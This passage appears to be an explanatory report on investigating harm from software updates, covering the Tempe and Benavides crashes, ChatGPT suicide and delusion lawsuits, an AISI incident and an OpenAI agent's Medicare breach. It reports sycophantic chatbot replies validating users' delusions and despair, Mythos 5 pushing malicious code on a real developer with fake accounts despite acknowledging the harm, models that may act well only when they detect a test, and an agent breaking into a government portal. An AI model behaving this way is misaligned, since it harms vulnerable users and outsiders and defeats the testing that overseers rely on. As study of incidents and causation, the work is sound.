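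Once the old version brakes, though, the video no longer matches what the car would have seen. The recorded car continued at 30 mph and covered 44 feet in the next second, while a braking car would have covered about 33. By then the old version is receiving images taken 11 feet too far forward, which show the cyclist closer than they would have been, so its later decisions can't be trusted. Engineers have to switch to a simulator that generates sensor data for the car's new position.

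The simulation also depends on guesses about how everyone else would have behaved. The cyclist might have heard the brakes and stopped in the car's path, or pedalled faster and got clear. A driver behind might have run into the braking car. With driver assistance, investigators also have to guess how the person at the wheel would have responded. If an earlier version of Autopilot had sounded a warning three seconds before the junction, McGee might have looked up and braked, or he might have ignored it, as he had ignored many others.

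Investigators can deal with some of this by varying the assumptions, because a result that holds across most plausible reactions is much more convincing than a single run. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 ways Herzberg might have moved to test whether the SUV's own automatic braking, which did not operate while Uber's system was driving, would have saved her. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

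Uber also ran the crash data through a newer version of its software. The NTSB reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 289 feet away and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. At 44 mph the car needed only gentle braking to stop in that distance, so small errors in the simulation would hardly matter. But Uber's engineers had revised the software after studying this crash, so its success here is weak evidence of how it would have treated other pedestrians. The replay also did not show that an earlier update had caused the death. Uber would have had to run an older version than the one in the car and find that it stopped in time.

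An outsider can seldom do any of this alone. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* recovered the snapshot from a computer that the police had kept for five years. To test an update, they would also have needed the previous version of Autopilot, hardware to run it on and a simulator, and they would probably have had to ask Tesla for all three.

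## Can a chatbot update be shown to have harmed a particular person?

Unlike a crash, a suicide or delusion blamed on a chatbot usually has no single moment for investigators to reconstruct. The harm may have built up over months and thousands of messages, and the company may have changed the model several times during that period.

The best-documented of these changes is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to users over 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

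### Four days in April

Companies refine a chatbot partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

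OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the system prompt (the instructions given to the model) may also have played a part. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI rewrote the prompt late on Sunday 27 April, before it restored the previous version of the model, and said this reduced much of the problem.

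The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the user trial results. The company later acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

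The company compared the two versions, gave dates and admitted a fault. This is good evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the update injured anyone. Georgetown Law lists replies that users posted, including one that praised a user for stopping medication, but a screenshot doesn't show what the user did next or whether the user was only testing the model.

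OpenAI's user trial was an A/B test, which normally assigns users to the old or new version at random. It could have measured harm directly, but OpenAI used it to measure ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A small trial would probably have missed a rare harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 10,000 users that is seven people a week. If an update doubled that to 14, the formula used earlier for crash rates would give an interval of 0.8 to 5.0 for the ratio, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

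The full rollout was large enough to reveal even a slight rise. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 0.07 percent would be 350,000 people. OpenAI could have run the same automated check on conversations from before, during and after those four days. Neither of its two reports on the update includes such a count.

### What the Raine family blames

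Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The April update can't have contributed to his death, because OpenAI released it two weeks later. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers blame GPT-4o's design and two earlier changes to the rules for how ChatGPT should behave:

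| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI replaces its 2022 guidelines with a document called the Model Spec |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | Adam begins using ChatGPT regularly, mostly for schoolwork |
| Late autumn 2024 | He writes about suicidal thoughts |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT begins discussing methods with him |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI revises the Model Spec |
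| 11 April 2025 | Adam dies |

Under the 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Under the May 2024 document, it was to let distressed users feel heard, point them to support and not "change or quit the conversation". The February revision moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

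The family's lawyers treat the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower. The later documents also barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. So the rules became looser, though probably by less than the lawyers argue.

OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a starting point for training, so a revision reaches users only when the company releases a model trained on it or gives the existing model new instructions. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-4o updates on 29 January and 27 March 2025, before and after the February revision. To blame the revision, the family has to show which release put it into effect on Adam's account.

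### What the chat logs show

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly four months after the May 2024 change, so his logs can't show how it responded to him under the old guidelines. They do cover the periods before and after the February change. His lawyers say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. OpenAI's automated system flagged two or three messages a week in December and more than 20 a week by April.

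But his use of ChatGPT was already changing. A count that doubled every five or six weeks from December would reach 20 by April without any jump in February. The lawyers themselves also say ChatGPT discussed methods in January, before the revision. A weekly count of flagged messages would show whether the trend changed when a new version came out.

The tenfold rise also has to be compared with how much Adam used ChatGPT. If his messages went from 30 to 300 a day, self-harm language made up about the same share of them as before. That wouldn't clear OpenAI, because the family argues partly that ChatGPT's design made Adam dependent on it, so the growth in use may itself have been part of the harm.

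OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that he had misused the chatbot (*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*).

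The family's lawyers quote a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so his prior illness is not in serious dispute. That history makes it harder to show that he would have lived without the change. However, it would also have made him more vulnerable to a chatbot that validated his despair, and US courts don't generally excuse a defendant because the injured person was unusually fragile.

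The warnings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then answer the dangerous question anyway. The lawyers' count, in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times, is no stronger as evidence, because ChatGPT's replies tend to be long and some of its mentions may have been in the warnings.

Investigators need to know how often ChatGPT referred Adam to help before and after the change. His lawyers say that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages. Suppose that 60 came before the change and 317 after it. These two invented histories both contain 105 referrals:

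| | Referrals before | Referrals after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT became less protective | 40 of 60 (67%) | 65 of 317 (21%) |
| Nothing changed | 17 of 60 (28%) | 88 of 317 (28%) |

Even a fall like the one in the first row might have another cause. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in single prompts, but only 73.5 percent of the time over several turns. ChatGPT might therefore have referred Adam to help less often as his conversations grew longer, even if the software hadn't changed. To separate the effect of an update from that of conversation length, an investigator would have to compare replies at similar points in conversations of similar length.

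The test results are strong evidence that GPT-4o had a flaw. They don't show that either revision of the rules introduced it.

### The other lawsuits

Other plaintiffs have sued over suicides, delusions or both. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases, listed in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Lawyers seeking the coordination said the first eight, including Raine, all concerned GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. Five of those eight cases involved deaths.

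OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, so even though the dates might suggest that it was to blame, a plaintiff would have to show that the injured person used ChatGPT during those days and that the replies mattered later. They could have mattered later because a belief can outlast the conversation that produced it, and flattering replies stay in the chat history that the restored version still uses.

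The update can't be the whole explanation for what happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian who says ChatGPT gave him delusions. The New York Times, which obtained his full transcript, reported that he spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery that could endanger the world. OpenAI had already gone back to the earlier version by then. Tech Justice Law's complaint for Brooks (2025) names GPT-4o itself as the defective product.

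Most of the plaintiffs object to features that GPT-4o kept from one update to the next, such as its memory, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree. They can win without showing that a particular change caused the harm, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did. But according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, says that ChatGPT caused his illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If he used ChatGPT often enough before May 2024, his logs would allow a comparison of his conversations before and after the upgrade, which Adam's logs do not.

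Courts have not yet tested most of these arguments. In August 2026, the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). A similar suit against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court reached the merits (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

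### Who can read the conversations?

Adam's parents learned what he had discussed with ChatGPT by searching his devices after he died. A family without the devices or the password has to ask the company for the chat records.

The estate of Suzanne Adams has had to sue to get evidence. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in August 2025, and her estate's lawyers argue that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The videos he posted of some of his conversations with ChatGPT don't show him discussing a plan to kill her. The estate says OpenAI refused to provide the full history, and the missing conversations could help either side. OpenAI also tried and failed to stop a separate suit by Soelberg's own estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

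A court can order disclosure quickly when it sees an immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within about a week a judge told the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. Disclosure ought to be easier to argue for when the user has died and the estate is asking, because this user was alive and had his own interest in privacy.

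Even when both sides have the logs, they can disagree about which parts to make public. OpenAI complained that the Raine family had quoted selectively, and it filed the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed, according to an update in OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). Outsiders who see only a selection can't calculate a referral rate from it, whether it contains the worst dozen exchanges or the hundred most responsible ones.

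### Can a flattering chatbot cause this kind of harm?

A family also has to establish general causation, and the evidence for it is much better for mild effects than for severe ones. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with about 1,600 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, which may be why OpenAI's trial users liked the April update.

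The experiment shows that flattery can change what people believe and intend, but not that it can make someone psychotic or suicidal. No ethics committee would approve a trial that assigned suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that agrees with them.

In a longer trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation, but did not vary how much the chatbot flattered them. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

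OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 show how common distress is among its users, not what causes it. The company estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. About 5 percent of US adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any year, so a product with this many users will have many suicidal ones even if it harms nobody. An investigator would want the same percentages for the weeks before and after each update.

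In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that perhaps 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still kill themselves. He took a tenth of the roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, because about a tenth of the world's people used ChatGPT. This assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so the figure can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate. The Raine family's lawyers nevertheless cite it as agreement that there is an epidemic.

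Danish researchers searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use appeared to have caused harm, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be higher, since the records only show chatbot use if a doctor asks about it and writes down the answer, or lower, if some of those patients would have deteriorated anyway.

Joseph Pierre and colleagues published a more detailed case in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, and her logs include chatbot replies that encouraged the idea. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had gone back to heavy chatbot use. But she had also stopped the antipsychotics and restarted prescription stimulants, which can cause psychosis, so the relapse is hard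 to use as a reversal test.

A sycophantic chatbot can probably make an existing delusion worse. It is much less certain whether such a chatbot can produce a delusion in a healthy person or cause a suicide that would not otherwise have happened.

### Months of conversation

Even when general causation is settled, a person's long relationship with a chatbot makes it hard to say what caused their harm. Someone who is getting worse may talk to the chatbot more, and their darker messages bring darker replies, which may make them worse still. A log shows the order of the messages but can't show how the person would have felt without them.

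An update may also have brought forward a breakdown that would have happened later anyway, as in the first leukaemia scenario. A court will miss that contribution if it considers only breakdowns that would never have happened without the update.

Ruling out other causes can help, but people's lives contain many. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder, which can produce mania without any chatbot. By contrast, Tech Justice Law (2026) represents the family of Mathias Habib, 15, who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, his case is stronger than most, though some teenagers who die by suicide hid their distress from everyone.

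The search for other causes can be hard on the bereaved. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raine family for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, as well as videos and eulogies. Friends may well know about other pressures on a teenager, so the request had some logic, but the family's lawyers called it harassment.

### Asking the old version

Investigators can answer part of the question by replaying a conversation on the model versions from before and after the update. They would give both versions the log up to a chosen message and collect perhaps 100 replies from each. Before comparing the replies, they must check that the newer version reproduces the behavior recorded in the log, which it may not do without the original system prompt and the user's saved memories.

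Suppose that the newer version gives a dangerous reply 30 times out of 100 and the older one 5 times. By the excess-fraction formula, there is at least an 83 percent chance that the older version would have answered this particular message safely:

(30 − 5) / 30 = 0.83

This is the probability that the update caused the reply, not the death. It would still be far better evidence about the update than the logs alone.

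The result of a replay can depend heavily on where in the conversation it starts, as Brooks's case shows. The New York Times gave parts of his transcript to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both continued much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his discovery to Gemini in a new conversation, it replied that the chance of the discovery being real was close to zero. A model that takes over midway receives hundreds of flattering replies as if they were its own, and tends to continue in the same style. A replay that starts late in the conversation could therefore suggest that an update was harmless even if it had started the problem weeks earlier.

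The fairest comparison of the two versions starts from the last message before the update took effect, since only the older version had shaped the conversation up to then. But investigators can directly compare only the first reply, because the person would have responded differently to a different answer. To compare later replies, they would have to simulate that person, much as crash engineers have to guess how a cyclist would have reacted.

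None of this is possible if the old version no longer exists. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after the court coordinated the 12 cases. Removing a model from ChatGPT doesn't require deleting its weights, so a court may still be able to order a replay. The replay would need the specific GPT-4o updates that each person used, together with the system prompts and safety filters of the time.

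Outsiders can't substitute a similar version for the original. In mid-2026 developers could still use a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024, but ChatGPT had received several updates between that date and spring 2025. The April 2025 update showed that even consecutive versions can behave very differently. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. That would preserve the most important part of a replay, but investigators would still need the prompts, memories and filters used with the model.

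## How are incidents involving AI agents reconstructed?

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and keeps working until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Like a chatbot, an agent can harm people through what it writes, but it can also delete files or break into a computer. One run may take hundreds of steps, so investigators have to find the step where things went wrong and what the model had seen by then.

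They work from a trace, the full record of a run. Suppose that an agent deletes a customer's files while tidying a shared folder, two days after an update. A full trace would contain:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| All instructions, from the company and the user | Whether anyone told the agent to leave those files alone |
| Exact model version | Whether the update had reached this run |
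| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words | How to set up a fair replay |
| Each tool call and its result, with times | What the agent did, and what it knew when it did it |
| Permissions in force | Whether the agent needed to be able to delete anything |
| Human approvals | Whether a person agreed to the deletion, and what that person saw on the screen |

On long tasks, the trace also needs to include any summaries the model worked from. When a run grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and a mistake in that summary can affect every later step.

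Many traces include the model's written reasoning, but companies may provide only a summary of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found refusals to continue in 15 to 45 percent of such summaries, depending on the model. It concluded that the refusals came from a second model that wrote the summaries. Someone reading only the summaries could easily think the agent had refused.

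### Why one replay isn't enough

Because language models are partly random, an agent can act differently on the same inputs, and small differences grow over a long run. One changed word in a search can bring back different pages, which lead to a different next step. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of leaving the recorded path at each of 50 steps, only about 36 percent of replays will follow that path to the end. Once a replay leaves the path, the recorded tool results no longer fit, and investigators need a working copy of the agent's environment or a simulator to supply new ones.

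Investigators therefore have to repeat the replay many times and report how often the fault occurs. If an agent deletes the files in 20 percent of runs, a single replay has an 80 percent chance of missing the fault, and a company that tried only once could truthfully say it had failed to reproduce it.

Suppose investigators run the folder task 40 times on each version. The new version deletes the files in 8 runs and the old version in 2, so the ratio of the rates is 4. The formula used earlier for crash rates needs a small adjustment here, because each run can go wrong only once:

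4 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/8 − 1/40 + 1/2 − 1/40)) = 0.9 to 17.7

The interval includes 1, so the versions may not differ. Shuffling the 80 results, as in Gao's test, leads to the same conclusion, because the 10 bad runs split 8 to 2 or more unevenly in about 9 percent of shuffles.

Investigators can collect more data by running each version again, which they can't do with crashes. With 80 runs on each version and the same rates, 16 against 4, the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 11.4. They should fix the number of runs in advance, because anyone who keeps adding runs until the interval excludes 1 has a good chance of finding a difference that isn't there.

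### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by having agents try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

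In the most serious test run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. The project's developer, a real person with no connection to the test, refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had described the developer as a "persona", meaning a fictional character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether that was an honest mistake. AISI (2026) published the results in October, with a summary called *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

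### How AISI replayed it

The researchers could not repeat the run on the live internet without endangering the same developer. They summarized the trace up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using the same process as in the original test. The model then continued from the summary for up to 50 turns. Another model, with no internet access, made up realistic results for the first model's tool calls, drawing on the original trace where it could.

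If Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. To test this, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the developer's account was older than the exercise and that the developer was not an authorised target. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. They also asked the models directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

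With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone real and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task, it went on attacking anyway, in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. (They counted preparing an attack as attacking.)

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary ordering the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they rightly find concerning. The drop from 25 runs to 3 is just as informative, because a direct order changed the model's behavior far more than facts about the developer did. With so few runs, the true attack rate under the order could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

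The researchers replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", in every experiment, so the replay was not an exact copy of the incident. The experiments show that the attack did not depend on those words, but the researchers would also have needed runs from the unedited summary to check the simulator itself. Opus 5, one of the models under study, both simulated the internet and classified the results, so any consistent error it made could affect all the rates.

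### What AISI concluded about the cause

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it treated evidence in a way that favoured the conclusion that would let it finish its task. When they asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use one too. All the invalid reasons they found favoured the view that the developer was simulated.

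Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons the longer an attack went on. New evidence doesn't explain the trend, because the tool results counted against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, were neutral in six, and favoured a link in only one. Opus 5 also made these judgements, based only on the tool calls and results.

The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning let them complete tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call their evidence indirect because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic could test this by training otherwise similar models with and without the suspected reward.

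Their findings also show that investigators can rely only partly on a model's written reasoning. In the replays where models attacked, between 11 and 57 percent of traces, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. An investigator who searched for an admission of bad intent would have missed many of the attacks.

### Comparing versions

Other models also continued the attack. Six of the seven in the main comparison often did so in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But every model started from a summary of Mythos 5's work, with a plan already under way, so the replay measured whether a model would stop an attack, not whether it would start one.

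A second experiment comes closer to that question. The researchers wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning after several failed attempts at the task, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside it:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
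| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

GPT-5.5 often continued Mythos 5's attack in the replay but never delivered an attack in this experiment. The replay count also included preparation, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the starting point matters a great deal.

The fall from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 is too large to be due to chance. The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because something that never happens in n independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 runs. These runs also weren't fully independent, because each scenario was used several times. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's length limit before finishing.

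AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute measured the rate of these attacks before GPT-6 Astra's public release. The rate rose with each version of the OpenAI models. But the tool results were fabricated, and GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that they were in 89 percent of its runs. It might act differently if it took its surroundings to be real.

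### Where Anthropic and AISI differ

Anthropic published its study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is also reviewing the transcripts.

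Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 attacked most and that newer models attacked far less, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

These positions are compatible, and AISI's data can't show how much each explanation contributes. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Comparing only the runs in which the reasoning never mentions a test wouldn't reliably fix this, because a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognize one. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its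 answers identified a test of alignment. Traces from ordinary use would help more, though measuring a rare kind of misconduct might take a very large number of them.

### The Medicare breach, seen from outside

AISI ran the test itself and had complete traces, including the unshortened reasoning. The Australian government had neither advantage when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

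| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website |
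| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told |

OpenAI discovered the breach by searching old records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything in June. The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find and document the breach, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The agency's slow handling of the email, which OpenAI had sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, added only nine days.

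Other organisations have also found incidents by searching stored traces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some runs that had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed runs, dating from January. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, it would probably not have found this one. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

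Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and ordered a forensic investigation. Investigators could use the government's own server to confirm the weakness and, if the June logs had survived, to see which files the agent had read. OpenAI said the agent had also created a small test file, and the server's record of that file could date the breach independently.

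Such evidence would help check OpenAI's statement that it found no sign of access to personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no such access was believed to have occurred "at this stage". The claim is plausible because, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*, the portal holds non-sensitive statistics.

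But a server log can't show what OpenAI had told the agent to do, which model version was running or how the agent had reasoned. OpenAI held those records. It offered to brief the agency and supply "supporting evidence", but the company chooses what to hand over unless the authorities can compel more. To attribute the incident to a particular model update, investigators would also need OpenAI to run the same task many times on the updated version and the one before it, in a copy of the portal.

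### The model, its permissions or its surroundings

When an agent does damage, the fault may lie in the model, in what people allowed it to do, or in the systems around it. Investigators can usually tell these apart by comparing the log of tool calls and results with the instructions and permissions in force at the time.

In the folder example, if the user had told the agent to leave the customer's files alone and it deleted them anyway, the fault lies in the model. If nobody had mentioned those files and the agent was allowed to delete anything, much of the fault lies in its permissions. If the storage software wrongly reported that the folder contained only duplicates, the agent acted reasonably on false information. Investigators could see this from the tool results, but not from a list of the agent's actions alone.

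Harm can require more than one fault, as in *Benavides*. Anthropic's four incidents happened because a misconfiguration connected the test systems to the internet, after the models had been told they had no access. That fault was in the models' environment and would show up in network records. But AISI's researchers note that Anthropic also found biased reasoning in Mythos 5 in these incidents.

AISI, by contrast, had switched on internet access deliberately and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI acknowledged its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Some challenges also had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with those instructions. Repeating these runs with corrected instructions would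 show how much the error contributed. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, which protects outsiders whichever model it is testing.

In the Medicare case, the portal had a weakness, and the agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Services Australia could find and repair the weakness without OpenAI's help, but investigators would need the agent's instructions and permissions to judge the model. If OpenAI had restricted the agent to public data, the agent broke a rule. If OpenAI had set no such limit, the model may still have been at fault for breaking in, but the decision to send it onto the open internet without that limit was also to blame.

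## What records does the law require developers to keep?

Investigators of the Medicare breach depended on the information OpenAI had kept and was willing to share. Several laws now require companies to keep or report some information of this kind. The requirements are most detailed for self-driving cars, and many of the requirements for other AI systems have not yet taken effect.

### The UN's recorder

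UN Regulation No. 157 (R157) covers automated lane keeping, which drives a car on motorway-type roads and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. The regulation requires each car with this feature to have a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. It came into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties, not including the United States.

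The 2023 text from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, requires an entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry gives the reason, the date and the time to within a second. The recorder can therefore show whether the software or the driver was in control, but it doesn't have to record what the sensors detected or why the software acted as it did. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN working party agreed in 2022 that establishing liability was not the recorder's main purpose.

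R157 does require that investigators be able to identify the software that was on the car at the time of each entry. A carmaker can meet this requirement with version numbers or with an identifier called the R157SWIN. Under R156, a companion rule on software updates, the identifier has to change only when an update affects the car's official approval, so two releases can share an identifier. R156 partly makes up for this by requiring carmakers to keep a register of the software versions behind each identifier, before and after every update. Approval authorities can ask to see the register, but R156 doesn't give an injured person that right.

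R157 sets no minimum retention period. When the recorder is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote in the 2023 text mentions a possible requirement of 2,500 entries, meant to cover six months of use at about 14 entries a day. With that capacity, a car that made 100 entries a day would start overwriting its oldest ones after 25 days. National law governs who may see the data, although anyone with access can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port.

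Robotaxis needed a broader rule, and on 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light vehicles. These vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, and manufacturers must monitor and report their performance on the road (UN News, 2026). An earlier draft required reports of "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). That wording could include dangerous driving that injures nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

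R157 took effect seven months after adoption, and on the same timetable Regulation No. 185 would take effect in January 2027. Officials were still amending its data-recording specifications in June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For anyone investigating an update, the important details are how long the data stays on the vehicle and whether each entry identifies the release.

### China's recorder keeps more

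China's mandatory standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024), has applied to new vehicle models seeking approval since 1 January 2026. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data* describes it as a technical basis for reconstructing accidents and determining liability.

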